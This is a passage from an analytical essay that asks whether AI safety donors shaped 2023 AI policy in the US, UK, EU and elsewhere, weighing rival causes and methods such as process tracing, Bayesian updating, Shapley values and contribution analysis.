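Officials had many reasons to act on AI in 2023 that owed little to philanthropists. ChatGPT had made the technology famous, AI companies were asking Congress for rules, governments were competing to lead, and some of the field's most respected scientists had become alarmed. Several countries where AI safety donors had funded few people also drew up AI rules that year. Their choices give some idea of what governments did without a funded network.

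### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842. (Their abstract describes a tenfold rise, but these figures show a little over sixfold.) *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) found an increase from 273 to 1,409 AI headlines in ten American and European newspapers. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage of ChatGPT picked up in January and February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter about a week later, so neither started the increase in coverage.

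The tone changed as well. Ryazanov and colleagues read 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase concerned fraud and similar abuses, though vague warnings about AI also roughly doubled. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their data run to the end of May 2023, after the pause letter was published, so a funded campaign may account for some of the alarm.

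Americans became more worried about AI in general, but not more worried about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 38 per cent were more concerned than excited in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023. In April 2023, 46 per cent of American adults told YouGov (2023) they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November, the figure was 43 per cent. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement between the two YouGov polls, with no lasting effect detectable in their results.

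The share of people in Britain who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in February 2022 to 17 per cent in mid-2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). YouGov published the higher figure about a week after Rishi Sunak responded to the extinction statement, so it is hard to separate the statement's effect from ChatGPT's. Even then, for every Briton who thought first of an apocalypse, three thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

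Politicians also talked about AI more in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey by a research institute at Stanford University, counted 181 AI bills in Congress that year, up from 88 the year before. Only one became law. Mentions of AI in the proceedings of 80 national legislatures rose from 1,247 to 2,175, though the count depends on the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives only 1,557 mentions for 2023, in 75 countries. Australia's parliament mentioned AI almost as often as the US Congress, although Australia had nothing like Washington's network of funded think tanks and fellows.

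ChatGPT sped up a trend that had begun years earlier. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that legislative mentions of AI had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016. ChatGPT is still the best explanation for why so many governments became interested at once, but it explains less well which subjects they chose. A minister who relied on newspapers would have read a lot about fraud, but might never have thought to ask a company whether its model could copy itself.

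### What the companies wanted

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to The Washington Times (2023). He also warned that AI tools might help people make biological weapons. He later said the easiest way to set a threshold would be by the amount of compute, though perhaps that was not the best way.

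Senators were receptive. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before, and that several of them said his comments had impressed them. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators, from both parties, who supported a new federal AI agency at the hearing.

Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), its plan for regulation. According to Fortune (2023), the company wanted licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that train and run them, and "know your customer" rules like those for banks. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would have left the new agency to define which models needed a licence. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft also praised much of a regulatory framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

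These requests weaken the case that parts of Biden's order came from RAND alone. Jeff Alstott had circulated his licensing proposal in April, before either company made its request, but a White House official who wanted to keep track of data centres and their customers could have taken the idea from Microsoft. By June, at least one large company and one funded think tank were proposing much the same thing.

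Critics thought companies asked for regulation out of self-interest. They argued that a licence only a rich company can obtain keeps out competitors, and that talk of extreme danger makes a product sound powerful and may distract politicians from the harm it is already doing. One objection is that companies resisted binding duties when a government proposed them. Altman threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act eight days after he had asked the Senate for licensing, and Google and Microsoft had lobbied to lighten the Act's duties on developers. By 2025 Altman was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

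Both sides can be right, since a company may support rules it has helped to write and oppose the rest. But none of the four decisions created the licence Altman and Smith had asked for, and the American order did little to keep out competitors. Small companies had nothing to report, and any company able to pay for a training run above 10^26 operations could easily afford the paperwork.

Company interest is more useful for explaining what governments left out. The American and British measures stayed close to what the companies had already accepted and gave nobody the power to delay a model's release. In the American case, the limits of presidential power may explain that equally well.

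The companies' arguments also partly overlapped with the donors'. Altman may have repeated the AI safety movement's warnings because he believed them, because they were useful to him, or both.

### Competition between governments

Between 30 October and 2 November 2023, Biden signed his order, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers, and Sunak held his summit. Governments knew the date of the summit in advance and had good reason to arrive with something to announce.

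At the Bletchley summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a separate American AI safety institute. Radanliev and Santos (2023) write in *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* that some British officials had hoped other countries would instead back the UK's taskforce as a tester of new models from around the world. Their account of the summit is short and cites no sources, and it also records that both governments denied any split. But the announcement is not in doubt, and it shows that the US government did not intend to leave the testing of American models to the UK.

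Altman encouraged this sort of ambition. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he told the Senate the United States "should lead here and do things first", though he thought a global arrangement would also be necessary.

Rivalry with China had already led American officials to think about AI in terms of computing power. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. Officials who had spent a year deciding which chips China could buy might naturally think of regulating AI models by the computation used to train them. However, this explanation also involves philanthropic influence, because the Washington Examiner gives the chip restrictions as its main example of what Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, achieved in government.

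A government can also try to lead by regulating less. Ritchie and colleagues describe how British ministers after Brexit saw a chance to offer lighter rules than the EU's. That ambition motivated the white paper of March 2023. Sunak then pursued British leadership in a different way, through the safety summit. Competition helps explain why governments hurried and why several wanted their own institution, but the same motive could have supported very different policies.

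### Hinton, Bengio and the two open letters

Geoffrey Hinton did not owe his reputation or his audience to AI safety donors. He had worked on neural networks for decades, and when he left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, newspapers would have covered it with or without a non-profit's help. He told interviewers that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people, so his warning was partly a response to the same progress that had alarmed others.

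The evidence on Yoshua Bengio is more mixed. He too was eminent long before he warned the public, but his institute in Montreal had received an Open Philanthropy grant, and his former student David Krueger had received money from effective altruist donors. Bengio could have heard the movement's arguments years before he took them up so publicly in 2023. This delay suggests that the new models influenced him more than any grant did, although the earlier arguments may have shaped how he interpreted what he saw.

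Philanthropy contributed most clearly to the two open letters, because donors had funded the organisations behind them. Bengio signed both, and Hinton signed the extinction statement. Without the letters, the two men could still have given interviews, but ministers would not have seen their names beside those of hundreds of other scientists and the heads of the main AI companies.

A show of agreement mattered because the most eminent scientists did not all agree. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but publicly dismissed fears of extinction. A minister who relied on reputation alone would have received contradictory advice.

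Famous people had also warned about AI before, without persuading the 2018 House of Lords committee. Ritchie and colleagues recall that the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and that Bill Gates wondered in 2015 why more people were not afraid. The 2023 warnings came from people who had built the technology, at a time when millions of others were trying it for themselves. Ministers had more reason to listen, but the warnings included little advice on what to do.

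### What other governments did

China regulated generative AI before any of the governments behind the four decisions. Its regulators approved rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, before ChatGPT's release, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Stanford HAI lists the main duties as preventing illegal content, verifying users' identities and obtaining consent for edits to people's faces or voices. A second set of rules, for generative AI services, followed on 15 August. Regulators had first proposed that companies "ensure" the truth and accuracy of their training data, but the final version required only "effective measures" to improve it.

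Neither set of Chinese rules used a compute threshold or required tests of whether AI could help with biological weapons. The government was mainly concerned with what people could read, see and publish. But worry about losing control of AI also appeared in countries without many funded researchers. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control.

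Canada's government introduced a bill on "high-impact" AI systems in June 2022. In September 2023 it added a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, in which it asked developers to assess possible misuse and test their systems against attack. In Brazil, a commission of legal experts finished a draft AI law in December 2022, and the president of the Senate introduced a bill based on it in May 2023. The bill sorted AI systems by risk and gave rights to the people they affected.

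The table compares these measures with the four decisions. Nobody has published a count of funded AI safety staff by country, so the last column is a rough judgement based on known grants and careers.

| Government | Main measures in 2023 | Compute threshold | Tests for catastrophic misuse | Funded AI safety network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order | 10^26 operations | Companies report their results | Dense |
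| United Kingdom | Summit and AI Safety Institute | None | Institute tests models | Dense |
| European Union | Agreement on the AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developers evaluate models with systemic risk | Few recorded grants, but active lobbyists |
| China | Rules on deep synthesis and generative AI | None | None in these rules | Thin |
| Japan, as chair of the G7 | Voluntary code for advanced AI | None | Developers test for weapons, cyber-attacks and self-replication | Thin in Japan, dense in some other members |
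| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI | None | General tests for misuse | Some, mainly around Bengio |
| Brazil | Senate bill | None | None | Very thin |

China and Brazil started regulating AI without a funded network and before ChatGPT was released. Their rules also lack the features most closely associated with the funded researchers. This fits the idea that philanthropy affected what AI policies contained more than whether governments adopted them.

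The G7 code is probably less of an exception than it looks, even though Japan chaired the talks and had few funded researchers. G7 leaders launched the negotiations, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023. The code's list of dangers closely follows the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July. Both lists include help with weapons, cyber-attacks and models that copy themselves. The Americans probably brought the list to the talks, so the code is better evidence of how policies spread between countries than of what Japan would have written alone.

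Compute thresholds did not always appear where funded networks were densest. Britain had a dense network but set no threshold, while the EU had few recorded grants and adopted a lower threshold than the US. EU negotiators probably took the figure in their draft from Biden's executive order, after Microsoft had suggested using compute.

A more serious difficulty is that funded researchers and leading AI companies were in the same places. Most of the largest models came from California, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A government with such companies nearby has more reason to test frontier models, and more people to ask about them, than Brazil's. China is the most useful case because it had large AI companies but few funded researchers. It did not adopt a compute threshold. However, its government also censors the internet, which is enough to explain why its rules concentrated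 on content.

Seven governments are too few for a reliable comparison, and they did not act separately. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and several European governments pledged AI safety institutes, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 report. The same table made a year later would show the British model in countries with hardly any funded researchers.

People and proposals also moved between countries, so a country with no grantees of its own may still have heard from grantees based elsewhere. Microsoft adapted its plan for Japan and for the UK. Alstott advised in both Washington and London, and Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to a meeting between Chinese and American scientists.

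### What the rival causes leave unexplained

ChatGPT, company interest and the scientists' warnings explain most of the Bletchley summit. The public was hearing about AI every day, company heads told Sunak the danger was real, and he had a chance to lead. These causes might have led Britain to set up a body to test models for cyber-attacks or bias, but they explain less well why the AI Safety Institute gave priority to loss of control. A further cause was that the taskforce had hired people who had studied that problem for years, often with donors' money.

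The rival causes explain the timing of Biden's order and the reports it required on safety tests that companies had already agreed to carry out. Altman's testimony makes it plausible that the White House would have chosen compute as its measure even without RAND. The lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data is much harder to explain this way. Neither Altman nor Microsoft seems to have asked for it, and it had little to do with chatbots. DNA screening was an older policy, but someone still had to connect it with AI.

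The Council was already drafting text on general-purpose models in 2021, so ChatGPT cannot be the only cause of the EU's rules for them. ChatGPT better explains why Parliament insisted on strict duties in 2023, and company lobbying helps explain why the final duties were lighter. None of this explains why the negotiators settled on a threshold ten times lower than the American one.

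## What a counterfactual claim about influence can establish

ChatGPT, the companies and the famous scientists don't explain every detail of the 2023 policies. Funded researchers may be responsible for the remaining details, but so may a cause that nobody has thought of. Crediting philanthropy means claiming that the policies would have been different if the donors had kept their money, and nobody observed what would have happened in that case.

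### What the claim says

In full, the claim is that an outcome would have been absent, later or different without some piece of funded work.

The claim that a policy would not exist without the funding is the hardest to defend. Someone who says that Britain would have no AI Safety Institute without the AI safety donors has to show that no minister, company or unfunded adviser would have created one. To support the claim that a policy would have come later, one needs a rough date by which somebody else would have acted. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave no such date when he wrote that policymakers would have been slower without its work. The claim that a policy would have been different is often easier to check because it concerns details. Suppose an early draft of Biden's order had a threshold of 10^25 operations, a funded expert then sent a memo recommending 10^26, and the next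 draft had the new figure. That sequence would be good evidence that the memo changed the text.

"Without" is ambiguous too. It could mean any of these:

- No grant. RAND does not receive $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, but Jason Matheny still runs it and Jeff Alstott still works there.
- No organisation. CSET never opens, so Matheny and Ben Buchanan take other jobs, perhaps in government.
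- No research field. No donor pays for work on AI risk in the decade before 2023, and many of the experts choose other subjects.

Removing one grant would probably change little, and RAND's accounts could show roughly how much. The effect of removing the whole field would be large, but nobody can say with confidence what would be left, partly because the same network helped to create some of the AI companies. People often mistakenly use evidence about the field to support a claim about a grant. For example, if RAND's staff already had their ideas when the April money arrived, the presence of those ideas in the order is very weak evidence of what the money did.

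### Traces that an explanation should leave

Process tracing, the method Wang used to study Mistral's lobbying in Europe, tests an explanation by looking for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

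In a hoop test, the investigator looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. In the story, the stable boy was drugged with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have added the curry. The police suspect an outsider, Fitzroy Simpson, but he could not have done this, so Holmes can rule him out. In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little, since most murderers get rid of the gun.

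Collier adds two other tests. A "straw in the wind" test makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, which a single piece of evidence rarely does in social science. The table shows how all four tests apply to the claim that White House officials took the 10^26 figure from RAND.

| Test | If the evidence exists | If it does not exist | Example |
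|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Claim slightly stronger | Claim slightly weaker | The same figure in Alstott's testimony and in the order |
| Hoop | Claim survives | Claim fails | RAND gave officials the figure before they settled on it |
| Smoking gun | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat weaker | A message in which an official adopts the figure because RAND recommended it |
| Doubly decisive | Claim confirmed and rivals eliminated | Claim fails | A complete drafting file that traces the figure to RAND alone |

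The claim that RAND had influence has passed one hoop test, because RAND acknowledges giving the White House recommendations for some of the provisions. The timing test is still open, because much of section 4 had probably taken shape before Alstott testified. If a draft from August already contained 10^26 and RAND had not yet mentioned the figure to anyone in government, the claim would fail. Outsiders cannot run this test because they have neither the drafts nor RAND's messages.

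Whether the shared figure is a smoking gun for RAND's influence depends on how surprising the match would be if RAND had nothing to do with it. Collier discusses a similar problem with a surgical knife carried by Straker, a horse trainer. If such a knife is exceptionally odd for a trainer to own, it confirms that he meant to injure the horse. If it is only a little unusual, it is a straw in the wind, meaning weak evidence. The figure of 10^26 is only a little unusual because it is a round number. Coincidence would be much harder to believe if Alstott and the order had both used 3.7 × 10^25.

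Holmes eliminated suspects until only the horse that had kicked Straker remained. Elimination works less well for an executive order, because rival explanations can be true together. Officials who had already restricted chip exports may have been thinking about computing power, and RAND may have given them a number. Evidence for one of these explanations does not count against the other. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends Sherry Zaks's work on rival explanations that do not exclude one another.

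### A worked example with invented numbers

The hoop and smoking-gun tests are extreme cases of Bayes' rule. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that they draw informally on Bayesian logic. To apply the rule, an analyst gives each explanation a probability before seeing the evidence, multiplies it by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

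The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before comparing the order with Alstott's testimony, a historian thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials took their threshold from RAND. If they did, the figures in the two texts have a 90 per cent chance of matching. If officials and RAND chose separately, the chance is 10 per cent. The historian then finds that the figures match. There was an 18 per cent chance (20 per cent of 90) that officials would take the figure from RAND and the texts would match, and an 8 per cent chance (80 per cent of 10) that they would choose separately and the texts would still match. The probability that RAND was the source therefore rises from 20 per cent to 18/26, or about 69 per cent.

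But the historian has forgotten something. RAND and the officials might both have taken the figure from the same place, such as a group of researchers who had been discussing thresholds that summer. Suppose this is as likely as a separate choice. The calculation becomes:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a match | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials took the figure from RAND | 20% | 90% | 18% | 31% |
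| Both took it from a common source | 40% | 90% | 36% | 62% |
| Each chose separately | 40% | 10% | 4% | 7% |

The match is still evidence of RAND's influence, but it now raises the probability only from 20 to 31 per cent. It mostly rules out a separate choice. Different numbers would change the result, but a plausible common source will always make the match less informative about RAND.

Better evidence could restore the case for RAND. Suppose the historian gets access to the officials' email and looks for a message crediting RAND with the figure. If RAND was the source, such a message has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If it was not, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone wrote one by mistake or out of politeness. Finding the message would raise the probability that RAND was the source from 31 per cent to 82 per cent, while a thorough search that found nothing would lower it from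 31 per cent to 19 per cent. Nobody outside government has been able to search the email, so the lack of a public message is no reason to lower the probability yet.

A common source for the figure weakens the claim that RAND influenced the order, but it may support the broader claim that philanthropy did. If the researchers who suggested the figure had themselves received money from AI safety donors, those donors could have affected the order without going through RAND.

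### Overdetermination, replacement and pre-emption

Suppose the historian does find the message, and everyone agrees that officials took the figure from RAND. The officials might still have chosen 10^26, or something close to it, if RAND had said nothing. This can happen in three common ways.

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough alone. By June 2023, Alstott of RAND and Microsoft had both asked for controls on the most capable AI models. If either request would have been enough to persuade the White House to do something about these models, removing one would not change the outcome, but removing both might change it a good deal. A historian who removes only one cause at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

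Replacement, which mostly concerns jobs, occurs when nobody else is doing the work but somebody else would have done it otherwise. If Horizon had not paid for a fellow in a senator's office, the office might have taken one from TechCongress. Horizon's effect is then the difference between what the two fellows would achieve. Suppose Horizon's fellow had a 30 per cent chance of getting an amendment adopted and the other would have had a 20 per cent chance. Horizon raised the amendment's chance of adoption by ten percentage points, even if its fellow wrote every word.

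Pre-emption happens when one cause produces an effect before another cause, already on its way, can do so. For example, a cook might smother a pan fire with a lid while someone else is running in with an extinguisher. The lid put out the fire, but without it the extinguisher would have done so a few seconds later. Similarly, British officials may have taken the term "frontier AI" from the paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented in Downing Street. If they had never seen the paper, they might have borrowed the term from the companies' Frontier Model Forum.

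In each of these cases, a historian who asks only whether the outcome would have happened anyway will find that it would, and may wrongly conclude that the funded work was irrelevant. But the outcome would often have come later or been different. Without the cook's lid, the burning would have lasted a few seconds longer. A substitute adviser might have arrived after the summit, or proposed a different test.

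Process tracing can reveal pre-emption, because one chain of events reaches the outcome and the other stops before it. To assess replacement, a historian needs to know who else applied for the job. Overdetermination is the hardest of the three to study, because both chains are complete and only the officials could say whether one would have been enough.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a minister will set up a testing institute only if at least two of three think tanks ask for it. All three ask, and she sets it up. If any one of them had not asked, the other two would still have persuaded her, so each had a counterfactual effect of zero, even though there would be no institute if none of them had asked.

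The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging how much each group adds when it joins, over every possible order of joining. Three groups can join in six orders. The minister changes her mind when the second group joins, so in each order that group adds the whole institute and the others add nothing. Each group comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

Suppose a minister will set up an institute only if three organisations all support it. Any one of them could stop it by withholding support, so each can later say truthfully that the institute would not exist without its work. If all three say this in their annual reports, the reports will together count three institutes instead of one, though each claim is true. A counterfactual claim describes what would have been different without one party, and several parties can each be necessary to the same result.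 The same happens along a chain from donor to think tank to adviser to minister, where each may be necessary and each may count the whole result. A reader who adds up the successes on the websites of AI safety groups and their funders could easily overestimate how much policy changed.

The Shapley value avoids this because its shares always add up to the whole. Under the stricter rule, the last group to join makes the difference, and each again gets a third. But the equal shares don't show a donor what a grant would achieve. If two of the think tanks already have money, a grant to the third produces the entire effect under the stricter rule but has no effect under the minister's original one.

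The shares also depend on who counts as a separate group. If one of the three necessary think tanks splits into two, and the minister insists on hearing from all four, each gets a quarter of the credit. Registering a new charity has then raised the combined share of the divided think tank's staff from a third to a half. This is a difficulty in AI safety, where many small organisations share donors, offices and former colleagues.

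The calculation also needs more counterfactuals than the simple claim does. With three groups, an analyst has to estimate the outcome under each of eight combinations of groups present or absent. With ten groups, there are 1,024 combinations, only one of which actually occurred.

### How evaluators work without a counterfactual

Foundations in other fields have faced the same problem for decades, and evaluators have developed ways to judge their work without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

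John Mayne, formerly of Canada's audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test by experiment. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide, he warned that the question of how far a programme caused an outcome may have no meaningful answer when many other things influenced it. He preferred to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. The evaluator sets out a theory of change, which is a step-by-step account of how the programme should produce its result and what has to be true for each step to work. Mayne would infer a contribution if four conditions hold:

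- the theory is plausible, and at least some of the people involved accept it;
- the programme carried out its planned activities;
- the expected chain of results occurred;
- the evaluator has examined other influences and has either ruled them out or given them their share.

For Horizon, the theory might be that grants pay for fellows, fellows join congressional offices, the offices understand AI better, and Congress passes better laws. Mayne distinguished between what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it can affect only indirectly. Horizon controls its training, can directly influence what a senator's staff know, and can affect laws only indirectly. There is less public evidence about its influence on staff than about its training, and less still about its effect on laws.

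According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), Mayne later based his method on causal packages. A cause may be too weak to produce a result alone but necessary to a package of causes that together produce it, even if other packages could have produced the same result. RAND's advice, a usable law and officials who were looking for a measure might together have been enough for a compute threshold. So might the same law and officials with advice from OpenAI instead. On this definition, RAND could be a cause of the threshold even if the order would have contained one anyway.

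Nielsen and Lemire write that Mayne first considered counterfactual designs superior and later grew sceptical of them, while funders of evaluations kept asking how much difference a programme had made. Towards the end of his career, he worked with colleagues on ways to estimate this. Palenberg's *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (2023) also traces his changing views on whether the method should address counterfactual questions at all. For campaigns that try to change policy, the evaluation consultancy Itad advises in *Tools and Tips* (2021) against using contribution analysis to attribute a result or calculate a return on investment. It recommends the method for studying the parts that different groups played.

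Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, doubt that anyone can usefully evaluate a single campaign. They compare the American campaign for health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the one for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. Both campaigns were long and expensive and used similar strategies. They write that the difference in outcome may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". They suggest that funders make many bets, judge them together over a long period, and assess the advocates instead of individual wins. A good organisation can read a changing political situation and adapt, and the people who work on an issue usually know which of their peers policymakers take seriously.

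This is close to how Open Philanthropy worked when it supported Matheny at one institution after another. But Teles and Schmitt also warn that people rate their friends too generously and their competitors too harshly. In a field as small as AI safety, where many experts know one another and have the same funder, a good reputation inside the network is weak evidence of influence outside it. Teles and Schmitt also advise using a long time horizon, which makes it harder to call the executive order a success, because Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

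*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods that political scientists use to study lobbying. Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because lobbying in private leaves gaps in the evidence. Comparing an outcome with what a group wanted tends to overestimate it, because the group may have wanted something that was going to happen anyway. Surveys measure only a group's reputation for influence. In EU trade policy, for example, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the non-governmental organisations. Dür recommends combining methods that err in opposite directions.

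By this reasoning, comparing Alstott's six recommendations with the order probably overstates RAND's influence, while the absence of public drafts makes that influence harder to see. Dür also points out that a group can be influential and still end up worse off, if it prevented something worse. This could be true of the Future of Life Institute, if it helped to keep binding rules in the AI Act.

Some measures also underrate the influence of groups with extreme demands, because they record how close the result was to each group's position, not how far the group moved it. Dür gives the example of the 1992 climate convention, where one such measure rated the United States as much less influential than the European Union or Japan. The same measure would give the letter calling for a six-month pause a low score, because no government imposed a pause. Measuring how far the letter moved policy requires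 knowing where policy would have gone without it.

Dür's review also cites a large American study of lobbying on 98 issues, in which a group's financial resources were a poor guide to whether it got what it wanted. This is a reason to be cautious about judging influence by the size of grants.

### Whether these methods lower the bar

A sceptic could say that evaluators have replaced the hard question with a test that almost any grantee can pass. "Contributed" may mean that a think tank supplied the key figure or that someone from it attended a meeting. Some evaluators share the worry. Nielsen and Lemire's review includes a 2012 study of UNESCO prizes that concluded that contribution analysis was not yet a rigorous way to measure impact. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that people now use the method in so many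 ways that it is unclear what sort of claim it supports. Teles and Schmitt's approach has the further problem that a funder's staff may end up judging people they chose and like.

Defenders reply that a different question can still be answered rigorously. In *Lost Causal*, Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman (2024) count the belief that only experiments can test causes rigorously among the myths that hold philanthropy back. They point out that foundations rely on theories of cause and effect every time they make a grant, whether or not they test them. The Institute of Development Studies' *CDI@10* suggests that evaluators concentrate on the steps that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would challenge. For RAND, that would mean checking whether officials had the figure before RAND gave it to them. Evidence that Matheny and Alstott had friends in the White House would add little, because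 nobody disputes those friendships.

The reply is valid for a claim that specifies how the grant led to the decision and what evidence would disprove it. Berger's statement that grantees "contributed" to the Bletchley summit specifies neither. The reply also does not justify treating a proven contribution as proof that the policy would not have existed without it.

### Capture and success

The claim that donors captured AI policy is counterfactual, though critics who make it seldom describe it that way. In his letter to RAND, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Senator Ted Cruz alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting an order that would protect established AI companies. If officials would have written much the same order without RAND, it is hard to see what RAND captured. Cruz therefore needs to know what they would otherwise have written, and so does Berger when he suggests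 that his grantees made governments act faster.

The same standard of evidence applies to critics and supporters of the funding. If the presence of funded experts is enough to show that Open Philanthropy captured the executive order, it is also enough to show that the grants succeeded. If the companies would have obtained similar rules anyway, the donors deserve less blame and less credit.

Critics can also object to conflicts of interest without making a counterfactual claim. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 Dustin Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

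### Claims the evidence supports and records that would settle more

The public record supports several claims about contribution. Funded experts advised the American and British governments. Donors' money put people in jobs where they could give such advice and paid for some early work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It is also reasonable to say that these experts made some technical provisions more likely. The evidence does not support assigning donors a percentage of the credit, estimating how many months they hastened a policy, or claiming that any of the four decisions would not have happened without them.

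Some of the missing evidence probably exists in files that outsiders have not seen.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of section 4.2 of the order, with officials' comments | When 10^26 entered the text and whether it replaced another figure |
| RAND's written recommendations to the White House | Whether RAND proposed the figure, and which of its ideas officials rejected |
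| RAND's project accounts for April to October 2023 | Whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the advice |
| Negotiators' papers from the last ten days of the AI Act talks | Who proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 |
| The British taskforce's shortlists | Who would have taken the jobs if the funded candidates had not applied |
| Applications that Open Philanthropy narrowly rejected | What similar groups did without its money |

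Applicants that Open Philanthropy narrowly rejected would be the closest thing to a control group. If they found money elsewhere and did much the same work, Open Philanthropy's grants made less difference than they seem to have made, whereas the grants made more difference if the rejected groups closed. Open Philanthropy could make this comparison itself, though there may be too few close decisions for a firm result. The comparison would also show only what happened to the groups, not what happened to government policy.

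The White House drafts would resolve the most questions about the order. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request papers from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, five years after he left office. The act also allows a former president to keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years, so some messages about section 4 may stay closed until January 2037.
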